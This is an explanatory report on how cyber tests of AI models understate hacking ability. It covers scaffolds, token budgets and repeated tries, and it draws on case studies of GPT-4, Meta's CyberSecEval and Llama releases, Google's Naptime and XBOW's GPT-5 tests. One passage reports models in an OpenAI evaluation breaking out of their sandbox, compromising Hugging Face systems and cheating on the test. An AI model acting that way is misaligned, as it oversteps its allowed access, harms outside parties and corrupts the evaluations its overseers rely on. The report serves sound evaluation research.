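# Underestimated AI hacking ability: effects on release decisions and public statements about risk

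## From a cyber test score to a release decision

AI models that write software can also find flaws in it, and the stronger ones can turn those flaws into working attacks. Developers therefore test a new model's hacking ability before they release it. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test leading models too. Developers use the scores to decide whether and how to release a model, and both developers and governments rely on the scores when telling the public how dangerous the model is.

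Large developers have mostly tied these tests to a capability threshold, a level of ability set in advance that triggers stronger safeguards. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives OpenAI's definition of its relevant level, High. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to hacking at scale, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

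Testers cannot measure a model's hacking ability directly. They have to draw it out with tools, prompts, a budget, repeated attempts or further training, a process called elicitation. If they draw out less than a capable outsider could, the score is too low. This error is called underelicitation, and it can be large. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation helped as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

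### Exercises, simulated networks and real software

Much of the testing uses capture-the-flag tasks, self-contained exercises that a model solves by retrieving a hidden string, the flag. A simple example is InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 such tasks from a practice site for high-school students. The model gets a task description and a command line, and reads the output of each command before issuing the next. Solving a task demonstrates one skill, such as breaking a weak cipher, and the task's level matters a great deal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence by an independent team with advisers from over 30 countries, mentions an AI system that placed in the top 3% at picoCTF, a high-school-level contest, but solved nothing at PlaidCTF, a professional one.

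A real intrusion chains dozens of steps across many machines. To test models under more realistic conditions, AISI built The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated network) in which a model must work through a 32-step attack on a company. A second AISI range involves a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Ranges can show whether a model can sustain a long operation. They may have no defenders, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, so success on a range doesn't show that a model would succeed on a monitored network.

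Instead of setting an exercise, testers can also have a model look for flaws in software that people actually use. Google's Big Sleep agent helped find a serious memory flaw in a widely used database engine this way. Finding a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maintainers, is very strong evidence of ability because there is no published solution for the model to have memorised. If a model finds nothing, testers learn very little, because nobody knows how many flaws there were to find. The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition, addressed this problem by planting flaws in real software, and one system found 77% of them. The competitors' systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. When AISI tested several models on its own systems,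 every model found something worth patching, and the institute expected them to find more with larger budgets.

### What a failed test leaves open

A model that solves a task by its own work can do that task, but when a model fails, testers learn only that it did not solve the task in that attempt with the tools and budget it had.

Some successes are not good evidence of hacking ability. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) asked an agent to submit flags for InterCode-CTF tasks without solving them, and it got nine right. Seven of those looked easy enough to guess, but the team still suspected that OpenAI's models had seen part of the benchmark in training. Models can also cheat. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had broken out of their isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw. They then compromised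 systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and obtained information that helped them cheat. The cheating invalidates the test score, but the break-in is stronger evidence of hacking ability than any result the test could have produced.

A model can fail a test for many reasons other than lack of ability, and testers have measured the effect of several. One is the scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. In Turtayev and colleagues' baseline, which was close to the benchmark's original one, agents had ten actions per task and a memory of their last five commands, and every output was cut to 500 characters. Agents often found the flag but ran out of turns before they could submit it. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 26 of 85 tasks (31%) in a single try. The team then showed the model its full history, installed the programs it kept trying to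 use and had it write out a thought before each action. GPT-4o's score rose to 83%, with no change to the model itself.

Repeated tries help even with a poor scaffold. On the same baseline, allowing ten tries instead of one raised the number of tasks GPT-4 solved from 40 to 53, and GPT-4o from 26 to 43. For recent models, AISI's capture-the-flag charts average five runs. A model that succeeds one time in ten will fail all five independent runs 59% of the time, yet that success rate may be enough for an attacker who can see whether an attack worked.

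A model's score also depends on its token budget, the cap on how much text it may read and write in one run. AISI found that models solved around 8% of its narrow cyber tasks only when the budget reached 10 million tokens or more, and some took up to 50 million. A run capped at 2.5 million, the limit used for AISI's chart of how long a task models can complete, would record those tasks as failures. The effect is starker on the ranges. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that performance rose log-linearly with computing budget, meaning that each tenfold increase produced roughly the same further gain, with no plateau observed. A range score therefore shows how far the model got before its budget ran out. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the testing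 company Irregular conclude that evaluators need large token budgets to understand recent models.

Refusals can lower a model's test score without lowering its hacking ability. A model trained to refuse hacking requests may also refuse the test, but an attacker who gets around the refusals through persuasion or retraining can still use the ability. Partly for this reason, developers often test three times, according to the Frontier Model Forum: before adding any safety measures, after adding them, and as close to release as possible. Testing close to release also helps because developers keep improving a model after the first tests, so a score from an earlier version can understate the ability of the released one.

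Even a near-perfect score can underestimate a model's ability. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost always complete the longest tasks in AISI's narrow suite, which run to 12 hours, so the suite cannot measure how much further their ability extends.

### From the score to the public statement

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out the argument a developer would have to make to get from a test score to a claim of safety. It starts with the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, then narrows this to particular risk models, such as a technical non-expert who uses the AI to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues derive proxy tasks from each risk model, and a test setting for each task. The last step is a result a tester can check, such as whether the model scored above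 a cybersecurity apprentice on a suite of flaw-finding tasks. Each step needs its own assumption: that the list of risk models leaves out nothing important, that the tasks fairly represent real work, and that the testing followed good practice.

A release decision follows the same links from the bottom up, starting with the score, and a qualification can be lost at each one. The score "26 of 85" was measured with ten actions, five remembered commands and one try, but people are more likely to pass on the number than these conditions.

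The developer must then judge whether the model has crossed a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, which speaks for the large developers, accepts that one evaluation is unlikely to settle this, and that it remains unclear which combination of evidence would. Several thresholds also depend on words like "significant", which nobody has defined precisely. With that much discretion, a developer can easily go from "the model did not do it in our tests" to "the model cannot do it". That inference is sound only if the testers tried about as hard as the attackers would. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework that commits the company to roughly this standard, saying that the resources for elicitation should match those of the attackers it worries about. The reviewers gave the framework 75% on this point, and wanted to know what resources the company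 assumed attackers have and how much computing power went into retraining the model for the tests.

The developer must then use this judgement to decide whether to release the model and, if so, with which of a few forms of access. Uncertainty in the judgement affects the decision only if someone has left a safety margin between the measured ability and the level at which the decision would change. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the institute's tests, also describes pre-deployment access as often brief, with testers trying to learn as much as possible before writing up the risks. Bengio and colleagues observe that a developer who takes longer may lose customers to a less cautious rival.

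The last step is the public statement. A press release has room for the rating "below High" but seldom for the token budget used in the test. CSIS asks evaluators to disclose the limits of their results and to stop presenting surface-level scores as complete measures of real-world risk. Readers can't easily work out those limits themselves, because developers keep much of the relevant information private.

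The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, says that third parties have "reportedly used scaffolding" to bring out more hacking ability in some models than tests before release had found. Policymakers are likely to repeat that claim, because the report is about as close to an official consensus as the field has, but the support for it is thin. The report cites the security company XBOW, which announced in August 2025 that it had drawn hidden hacking ability out of OpenAI's GPT-5, and Turtayev and colleagues, whose headline result is 95% on InterCode-CTF, compared with 29% in an earlier Google DeepMind study. But DeepMind tested Gemini 1.0, while the 95% came from an agent running on GPT-4o and o1-preview, so some of the difference surely comes from the models. Turtayev and colleagues also say their result contradicts OpenAI's own report on GPT-4o, without comparing the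 two on the same tasks. The gains they got without changing the model are better evidence. They show that a weak set-up can hide a lot of ability, but not that this happened in a particular release test.

### Absolute, comparative and marginal claims

Developers and governments base three kinds of public claim on cyber test scores, and later evidence can contradict one kind without contradicting another.

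| Claim | Typical wording | Evidence that would contradict it | Evidence that would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | The model is below the threshold | The same model does what the threshold describes, with resources a plausible attacker has | A better score that still falls short of the threshold |
| Comparative | The model is behind other models | Equally thorough tests of all the models reverse the order | A better score for one model alone |
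| Marginal | Release adds little to what is already available | The model enables an attack that existing models and tools do not | Proof that the model is dangerous, if equally dangerous ones were already out |

The 95% score on InterCode-CTF is less damaging than it sounds. It shows that earlier testers underestimated what language models could do on high-school exercises, but not that any model is near OpenAI's High threshold.

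Comparative claims hold up better under weak elicitation because a poor scaffold holds every model back, though not necessarily equally. In the baseline runs by Turtayev and colleagues, GPT-4 solved 14 more tasks than GPT-4o with one try and 10 more with ten tries. When AISI searched its own systems, it likewise found that different models had different strengths and might suit different ways of working. A scaffold built around one model can make that model look better than it is relative to the others.

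Claims about the risk a release would add rest on two estimates, one of the new model's ability and one of the ability of models already available. The release adds more risk than testers think if they underestimate only the new model, and less if they underestimate only the existing ones. The added risk also depends on the user, because a state agency already has skills that a novice lacks. CSIS wants tests to compare what each could do with and without the model. No single test can solve the problem of cumulative risk. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each of which adds an acceptable amount of risk, can add up to a large increase in total risk.

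### Why open weights raise the cost of an error

A developer who learns that its tests underestimated a closed model's hacking ability can still add filters, close accounts or withdraw the model. These measures don't work on an open-weight model once it is released, because anyone can download, run and modify its parameters. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but Bengio and colleagues note that motivated users can still get the model elsewhere or keep the copy they have. Users can also remove the safeguards with further training, and a corrected version reaches only those who choose to install it. So if a model scored low because it refused test tasks, the score doesn't show what it can do once users have removed its safeguards.

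The estimate also has to stay accurate after release, because someone may build a much better scaffold a year later, and it will work on every copy in circulation. For this reason, Goemans and colleagues say that a safety argument for an open model may need more foresight and a more future-proof account of the risks than one for a model the developer can take offline.

Open release helps with testing because many more people can probe the model, and one of them may find something the developer missed, but only after the release, when the developer can no longer act on it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits of open release may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous, but a developer has to judge whether a model is that weak from the same kind of tests.

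## GPT-4 and Meta's CyberSecEval 2, 2023–2024

By 2026 the leading models could find previously unknown flaws in real software. In 2023 and 2024 developers told the public that their models could do very little of this, and the models of that time were much weaker. Later progress therefore doesn't show that the early estimates were too low. Better evidence comes from people who gave the same models, or closely related ones, better tools.

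### OpenAI's claims about GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and described the model's risks, and how it had tested for them, in a system card included in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 "doesn't improve upon existing tools for reconnaissance, vulnerability exploitation, and network navigation". For harder work such as "novel vulnerability identification", it rated the model "less effective than existing tools". It cited GPT-4's tendency to make things up and its limited context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

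The evidence came from outside security experts whom OpenAI had hired. They found that GPT-4 could explain some flaws if the source code fit in the context window, but "performed poorly at building exploits" for those flaws. The cybersecurity section of the system card does not include the number of tasks, the success rate or the tools the experts gave the model.

OpenAI was more careful about another risk. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources. The test used a simple program that let the model run code and delegate work to copies of itself. GPT-4 failed, but OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would need further experiments, on the final version of the model and with the testers' own fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). OpenAI did not attach this condition to its hacking claims, although it had said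 that the whole card did not cover custom fine-tuning.

Both hacking claims compare GPT-4 with tools attackers already had, so they are claims about marginal risk. GPT-4 was a closed model, so OpenAI could still respond if the estimate proved too low.

### GPT-4 agents and published flaws

A year later, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 15 flaws that were already public but that many users might not yet have patched. All were in open-source software that the researchers could run safely in isolation. Fourteen came from the CVE database, the public catalogue of known flaws, and one from an academic paper. The affected software ranged from website plug-ins to Python packages, and eight of the flaws were rated high or critical in severity.

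The agent was simple, with 91 lines of code. It could browse websites, search the web, use a command line, edit files and run code, and its prompt encouraged it to be creative and keep trying different approaches. When given the published description of each flaw, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) in at least one of five attempts, with a success rate of 40% per attempt. Nine other models, including GPT-3.5 and three versions of Meta's Llama 2, exploited none. Two widely used open-source security tools, ZAP and Metasploit, also exploited none, though Fang and colleagues could not run them on several of the flaws because the tools don't work on targets such as Python packages.

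Without the descriptions, GPT-4's success rate fell to 7%, or one flaw out of 15. The model identified the right flaw in a third of the cases but could exploit only one of those.

An obvious objection is that the descriptions gave GPT-4 much of what it needed to exploit the flaws. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), a later set of tests from Meta, cites a stronger version by the security researcher Chris Rohlf, who argued that the agent may have been applying exploits that other people had already published. Eleven of the 15 flaws became public after the model's training data ended, and GPT-4 still exploited nine of those. It can't have memorized exploits for those nine, but it could search the web for them. Fang and colleagues point out that many descriptions contain no step-by-step instructions. They also withheld their prompt at OpenAI's request, which makes the dispute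 harder for outsiders to settle.

If Rohlf is right, the study is weak evidence against OpenAI's first claim, because Metasploit already lets people apply known exploits. Otherwise, GPT-4 improved on existing exploitation tools for at least some kinds of flaw. Even then, the study would not show that OpenAI's testers had missed the ability, because Fang and colleagues used a newer model. The GPT-4 in the system card finished training in August 2022, while the one Fang and colleagues used had a knowledge cutoff of November 2023.

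The study's result on finding new flaws is consistent with OpenAI's assessment. The agent's score of one in 15 without a description is poor, though it too may be an underestimate. The agent typically picked one type of attack and kept trying variations of it when a different type would have worked. Fang and colleagues expected that a separate planning step, or helper agents that each tried a different attack, would raise the score.

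By 2024 OpenAI had changed how it tested. For the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), it gave GPT-4o 172 capture-the-flag tasks, a version of Linux with hacking tools installed, up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt and ten attempts per task. The model solved 19% of the high-school tasks, none of the college tasks and 1% of the professional tasks. It often stuck with a strategy that had failed, or filled its context window by printing large files. A better scaffold can reduce both problems, and Turtayev and colleagues later got GPT-4o to solve 83% of a different set of high-school tasks. The two sets may differ in difficulty, but tools and repeated attempts don't guarantee good elicitation.

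### How Meta tested for exploitation

Meta published its own tests on 18 April 2024. *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) measured, among other things, how readily models agree to help with an attack and how easily hidden instructions can mislead them. It also included a new test of whether a model could exploit a flaw in a short program.

Each program was about 100 lines long and self-contained. Some tests required only an input that met a list of conditions. Others involved SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query, or buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data to memory than the space set aside for it. The last group covered a wider range of memory errors. Scores ran from 0 to 1, with partial credit on some tests.

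The design was careful in some ways. Bhatt and colleagues generated most of the programs at random, so no model could have memorised the answers, and they stored a working solution for each generated program, which showed that the task was possible. They also queried each model several times, but they averaged the scores, which does not account for an attacker's ability to try repeatedly.

The weakness of the memory tests was in the prompt. Glazunov and Brand (2024), researchers at Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software, reported that the model received a whole source file and had to give a single answer in a fixed format, without writing out any reasoning. It could not run the program, inspect its memory or revise an answer that was nearly right, and few human experts would accept those conditions.

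No model did well. Most scored zero on every SQL injection test, where GPT-4 scored 20%, and most scored zero on the buffer overflow tests. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states". They added that models with more general coding ability had scored better, so exploitation ability might grow as coding improved. The forecast was sensible, but the conclusion was broader than the tests supported, because they had measured only what models could do in one reply without tools or written reasoning.

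### What Google changed

Glazunov and Brand had been working since mid-2023 on a scaffold called Naptime. In June 2024 they published its results on Meta's two sets of memory tests.

Naptime lets a model work roughly as a human researcher does. The model can use a code browser to look up functions and the places where a program uses them. It can run Python scripts for exact calculations, which language models often get wrong, and use a debugger to run the target program and inspect its memory. It reports an apparent success through another tool, and the system automatically checks whether the attack worked. The model can reason in writing throughout. Each attempt has up to 16 steps, and the researchers allowed up to 20 independent attempts because they had found that models seldom explore several ideas well within one. The extra attempts are useful because the automatic check means nobody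 has to sort successes from failures by hand.

The top score on buffer overflows rose from 0.05 to 1.00, and on advanced memory corruption from 0.24 to 0.76. Several changes contributed, and their effects can be roughly separated using the results for GPT-4 Turbo. The "crash detector" in the table is AddressSanitizer, a standard tool that reliably stops a program when a memory error occurs.

| Set-up for GPT-4 Turbo | Buffer overflow | Advanced memory corruption | Same, with an unintended shortcut removed |
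|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's published score | 0.05 | 0.16 | not run |
| Meta's prompt, rerun by Google, one try | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Meta's prompt plus crash detector, one try | not run | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Meta's prompt, 20 tries (memory corruption with crash detector) | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, one try | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 20 tries | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

None of the headline gain came from newer models. Google also tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash, which are not in Meta's paper, but both top scores came from GPT-4 Turbo, which Meta had tested.

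Most of the improvement on buffer overflows came from the scaffold. Twenty tries with Meta's prompt raised the score only from 0.02 to 0.20, and every success was partial, worth half a point. A single try with Naptime scored 0.71, though the model had more chances within that try because it could run the program and correct itself. By the tenth try, the score had reached 1.00.

On the memory-corruption test, the starting figure of 0.24 was the previous top score, while GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.16, so the model's own gain was larger than the headline gain. But the crash detector alone doubled its score to 0.32, with no change to the model or the prompt, because it caught some errors that had been missed. On a single try, Naptime added only 0.04 to that. With 20 tries, the score was 0.42 without Naptime and 0.76 with it, so repeated attempts helped much more when the model had the tools.

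Glazunov and Brand also noticed that many of these programs could easily be crashed in a way Meta had not intended. When they fixed this, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55. The fairest summary of the memory-corruption result is therefore a rise from 0.12 to 0.55, which is still large.

Not every model gained as much. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached only 0.21 on buffer overflows after 20 tries with Naptime, because a model has to chain many tool calls correctly to benefit from the tools. On a single try at memory corruption, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored slightly lower with Naptime (0.26) than with Meta's prompt and the crash detector (0.28).

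Meta's prompt for the buffer overflow tests did not include the instruction to exploit a flaw, and Google at first left this unchanged. When the researchers added one sentence explaining the task, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score after 20 tries rose from 0.26 to 0.72, so much of its apparent inability came from the unclear prompt.

Google's own set-up did not reach the limit of what models could do either. When the researchers doubled the number of steps per attempt to 32, Gemini 1.5 Pro's best memory-corruption score rose from 0.60 to 0.76. They had not searched extensively for the best settings because the benchmark was not their main goal.

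### What the higher scores meant

Google described the gain as "up to 20x". That figure is correct for buffer overflows, but it is so large mainly because the first score was close to zero, and it does not directly measure a safety margin.

Naptime plainly showed that Meta's scores were not a reliable measure of what the models could do. It is less clear that it contradicted Meta's conclusion. Glazunov and Brand presented that conclusion as a claim that models were incapable of this kind of work, which is stronger than what Bhatt and colleagues had written. The two teams also had similar views on real-world disruption. Project Zero thought models still needed substantial progress before they could make a meaningful difference to the daily work of security researchers.

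Its reasons were good. Every program in Meta's tests has a flaw that the model can reach through the program's input. In large, real software, much of the difficulty is working out where to look and what an attacker can control, and a perfect score on 100-line programs is weak evidence that a model can do either.

The benchmark underestimated the models, and a second problem is that Meta overestimated what passing it would mean. Bhatt and colleagues had written that models solving the tests reliably would indicate a "significant breakthrough in exploiting vulnerabilities". Two months later GPT-4 Turbo solved all the buffer overflow tests, but the researchers who got it to do so called the research it could perform "admittedly rather basic".

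Better evidence of real-world ability came within months. Naptime grew into Big Sleep, a joint project of Project Zero and Google DeepMind. In November 2024 Google announced that Big Sleep had found an exploitable memory flaw in the database engine SQLite, which the developers fixed before it reached an official release. This was an unknown flaw in real software, which Meta's short programs could not test for. But one flaw doesn't establish a success rate, and a more developed agent found it, so the discovery doesn't prove that the models of April 2024 could have done the same.

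### What Meta said when it released Llama 3

Meta released the first two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on the day it published CyberSecEval 2. Both were open-weight.

In *Our responsible approach to Meta AI and Meta Llama 3*, Meta (2024) reported that it had evaluated Llama 3 with CyberSecEval and addressed issues before launch. But it described the suite as a measure of how likely a model is to help carry out an attack. That likelihood depends mainly on whether the model complies with requests, and a developer can lower it by training the model to refuse. *Introducing Meta Llama 3* (Meta, 2024), the launch announcement, mentions testing for cyber misuse but contains no cyber scores.

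Neither statement cites the exploitation results as a reason why release was safe. Meta had those results, since Llama 3 70B was among the models Bhatt and colleagues tested. It may have found them reassuring, but the two statements don't show that it did.

Meta was more explicit about a larger model, with over 400 billion parameters, that it was still training. It promised to decide "when, whether, and how" to release that model only after further safety evaluations.

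### What Meta said when it released Llama 3.1

Meta released the large model, Llama 3.1 405B, on 23 July 2024, again with open weights. Meta's *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024) listed four kinds of cyber evaluation, including autonomous discovery and exploitation of software flaws. Across all four, Meta wrote, "we have not detected a meaningful uplift in actor abilities".

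Wan and colleagues published the details the same day in CyberSecEval 3. To test exploitation, they reused the small programs from CyberSecEval 2 and again used zero-shot prompting, in which a model gets the task without worked examples. Llama 3.1 405B beat GPT-4 Turbo by 22% or 23% (the paper gives both figures), which they judged to be incremental progress but not a breakthrough. They cited Naptime, acknowledged that tools and a scaffold could improve the results, and left this for future work.

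Meta put off that work until after a release it could not reverse. In its release statement, Meta reported finding no meaningful uplift but did not mention that the exploitation tests had used no tools, a limitation disclosed in the paper.

Wan and colleagues also argued that finding real flaws takes many steps and feedback from analysis tools, and that this was beyond what language models could then do. In the Naptime project, GPT-4 Turbo had just used a debugger in this way, though only on tiny programs. Their claim was better supported for large real programs, because in July 2024 Big Sleep had not yet announced the flaw it found in SQLite.

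Besides the exploitation tests, Meta's claim rested on a study of 62 Meta employees, half of them security experts. They spent an hour on a hacking challenge without Llama and then an hour on a similar one with it. Novices completed 22% more phases with the model and experts 6% fewer, but neither difference was statistically significant. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that results varied so much from person to person that the study could detect only large effects. It also could not fully separate the model's help from practice gained in the first hour. The phrase "have not detected" accurately describes such a result, but readers could easily take it to mean "there is none".

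In another test, Llama models tried to carry out the stages of a ransomware attack on a computer with known flaws. They mapped the network well, but every attempt at exploitation failed. The researchers had not tried prompts that make a model plan or reason step by step, and they warned that skilled attackers might get better results with better prompts, a scaffold or fine-tuning. They still called the risk of autonomous attacks low, "given its very limited assessed capabilities", though they had assessed those capabilities without the planning and reasoning prompts.

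In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its main technical paper on the models, Meta cited CyberSecEval 2's challenges and wrote that Llama 3 does not outperform common tools that don't use language models. The published CyberSecEval 2 results can't support that comparison, because they cover only language models and not tools such as ZAP and Metasploit.

Meta relied on scores from weak elicitation when it told the public about the risk from Llama 3.1. It is less clear how much those scores influenced the decision to release the model. Meta evaluated the model before release, as it had promised, but its documents don't show what result would have led it to hold the model back.

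Google also did not show that Meta's claim was false. Glazunov and Brand tested only GPT and Gemini models in the published comparison, so their results don't show how Llama 3.1 405B would have done with Naptime. A large gain is plausible, since the model had outscored GPT-4 Turbo under Meta's conditions, but it shouldn't be assumed, because the results for other models were uneven. Even with a large gain, much of Meta's claim might still have been true. Wan and colleagues also argued that the model's risks were comparable to those of other leading models, and this would still hold if better tools helped all of them about equally. However, that comparison leaves out the difference between a closed model such as GPT-4 Turbo and an open-weight one.

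### What the US government concluded about open weights

On 30 July 2024, a week after Llama 3.1 came out, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report to the White House with recommendations on open-weight models. A low estimate of AI hacking ability could have mattered a great deal to those recommendations. The report's *Public Safety* chapter considered two risks, one of which included offensive cyber operations through automated discovery of flaws.

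NTIA (2024) recommended in its fact sheet that the government watch for emerging risks but not restrict open weights for the systems then available. In its report, quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), NTIA argued that existing evidence made it hard to predict what open models would be able to do, and that even with perfect predictions, "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult". NTIA therefore preferred to gather better evidence and improve research methods first.

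Meta reported that it had tested for uplift and found none that was meaningful. NTIA instead argued that nobody could yet measure the added risk well enough to justify restrictions. That stated reason gives no grounds for attributing its recommendation to low scores on CyberSecEval or any other test. Test results may have reached NTIA indirectly through the public comments it drew on for the report, but its argument doesn't depend on them.

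An argument based on uncertainty is weakened less by a bad benchmark, because a higher score from better tools would only confirm that hacking ability was hard to measure. But the same uncertainty can also support the opposite policy of delaying a release that nobody can reverse.

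## GPT-5 and the XBOW tests, August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, a year after Llama 3.1, and tested its hacking ability far more thoroughly than Meta had tested Llama's. OpenAI gave GPT-5 a command line, standard hacking tools, simulated networks and up to 30 attempts, and an outside company ran its own tests. OpenAI concluded that the model was about as good at hacking as its predecessor o3 and remained below the High threshold. Eight days later, the security company XBOW announced that GPT-5 had doubled XBOW's hacking agent's performance.

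Only one sentence in OpenAI's document is hard to reconcile with XBOW's results, and it came from the outside testers.

### OpenAI's own tests

The main model in the tests was gpt-5-thinking, which reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI also tested a smaller version, gpt-5-thinking-mini. It compared both with o3, which was also its baseline for the open-weight models it released the same week. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) concludes that the GPT-5 series "does not meet the threshold for high cyber risk".

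OpenAI gave each model 16 attempts at each of over 100 public capture-the-flag tasks and reported pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. Neither GPT-5 model improved on earlier releases. o3 still had the best score on professional tasks, and ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI had launched in July, had the best score on college tasks.

The cyber range had five scenarios, up from two in earlier releases. OpenAI rated four light and one medium. A light scenario requires deep knowledge of one kind of attack or shallow knowledge of several, while the medium one requires deep knowledge and a longer chain of steps. Each model had 30 trials per scenario. In the main condition, the model got a goal and a login key, and OpenAI again reported pass@12. In the easier condition, it also got a rough plan of attack, and OpenAI reported pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

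Without hints, gpt-5-thinking solved none of the five scenarios. With hints, it occasionally solved two of the light ones. The smaller model did better, solving one light scenario without hints in two of 30 trials. With hints, it solved that scenario consistently and two other light ones a few times, and it became the first OpenAI model to solve the medium scenario, an attack on an online shop.

A smaller model doesn't usually beat a larger one from the same family. OpenAI thought this probably happened because gpt-5-thinking typically made shorter runs. If so, gpt-5-thinking's score partly reflects how soon it stopped, which an attacker can change by telling it to continue. When the testing company Irregular later tested GPT-5.3-Codex, it resumed the run whenever the agent gave up.

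The number of trials also mattered. ChatGPT agent failed all 16 trials of the same light scenario in July, then solved it once in 30. Even 30 trials may be too few, since a model with a 5% success rate has about a 21% chance of failing all of them. Pass@12 magnifies small differences, because by the usual formula one success in 30 trials gives a pass@12 of 40%, and two give 65%.

### Pattern Labs' external test

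Pattern Labs, since renamed Irregular, tested gpt-5-thinking at OpenAI's request. The challenges covered avoiding detection, attacking simulated networks, and finding and exploiting flaws. The model had 50 turns per challenge and several runs at each. It solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones.

Pattern Labs found GPT-5 better than o3. GPT-5 solved several challenges that o3 had failed, including one that required working out from log files how to attack a machine on a small network. It also got further than o3 on some hard challenges that it didn't finish. OpenAI had found the two models comparable, so the same document already contained two different results before XBOW had published anything.

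Pattern Labs concluded that GPT-5 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. The system card adds that the model does not automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or "enable the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". Both phrases closely follow OpenAI's definition of High, but under that definition a model is High if it *automates* the discovery and exploitation of such flaws. Saying that GPT-5 does not *enable* this is a much stronger claim, because a model can help people find flaws without being able to do the whole job alone.

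Irregular's *Evaluating GPT-5's Cybersecurity Capabilities* describes the failures in more detail. The model sometimes identified the right approach but didn't pursue it, either because it doubted the approach would work or because it tried a simpler idea instead. The testers called it "capable of sophisticated reasoning and execution, but not reliably". A scaffold like Naptime can make up for much of this unreliability. With only fifty turns, the model also had little room to recover from a wrong start. When Irregular tested GPT-5.2-Codex in December 2025, it allowed up to 1,000 turns per challenge.

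### What XBOW measured

XBOW sells an automated system for penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its software and report the flaws. XBOW therefore has a commercial interest in showing that models perform better with its scaffold. The scaffold gives the model tools designed for language models and divides the work among agents that specialise in different kinds of flaw. A coordinator sets the agents' priorities, and validators check each exploit before XBOW reports it.

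Before GPT-5, XBOW's best results came from what it called an alloy, a mix of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. de Moor and Ziegler (2025), in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, compared the same agent with each engine:

| Measure | Sonnet/Gemini mix | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on XBOW's internal benchmark | 55% | 79% |
| Median iterations to build an exploit | 24 | 17 |
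| Share of the other set-up's findings rediscovered in one run | 23% | 70% |
| False positives in tests for file-read flaws | 18% | 0% |

XBOW also repeated a live demonstration from the previous week's Black Hat security conference. The targets were production systems from HackerOne, a platform through which companies invite hackers to look for flaws. The agent with GPT-5 breached nearly twice as many targets in the same time.

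The "doubling" in the title fits the live targets better than the benchmark, where the pass rate rose by a factor of about 1.4. GPT-5 may have done as much work in 17 iterations as the other models did in 24, since de Moor and Ziegler also observed that it packs long sequences of commands into a single iteration. XBOW's validator also accepted some of GPT-5's false reports of cross-site scripting, a common web flaw.

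More seriously, the experiment doesn't support the title's main claim. XBOW kept the scaffold fixed and changed the model, which showed that GPT-5 clearly works better in that scaffold than the Sonnet/Gemini mix. To measure how much ability the scaffold had "unleashed", XBOW would have had to run GPT-5 on the same tasks without it, and its announcement contains no such comparison. OpenAI's scores can't replace that comparison because they come from different tasks.

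### GPT-5 without a specialised scaffold

Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, came closer to the missing comparison. They ran GPT-5 in three ordinary coding agents, with no security features, on 104 web-hacking tasks that XBOW had made public. These tasks are separate from XBOW's internal benchmark. Each agent went through the tasks twice, with a spending cap of $0.75 per task.

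In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, GPT-5 solved 67.3% of the tasks per pass. MAPTA, a purpose-built hacking system, had a reported score of 76.9% with the same model, so the specialised scaffold added about ten percentage points. A second pass with Codex gave about the same gain, as the two passes together solved 77.9%.

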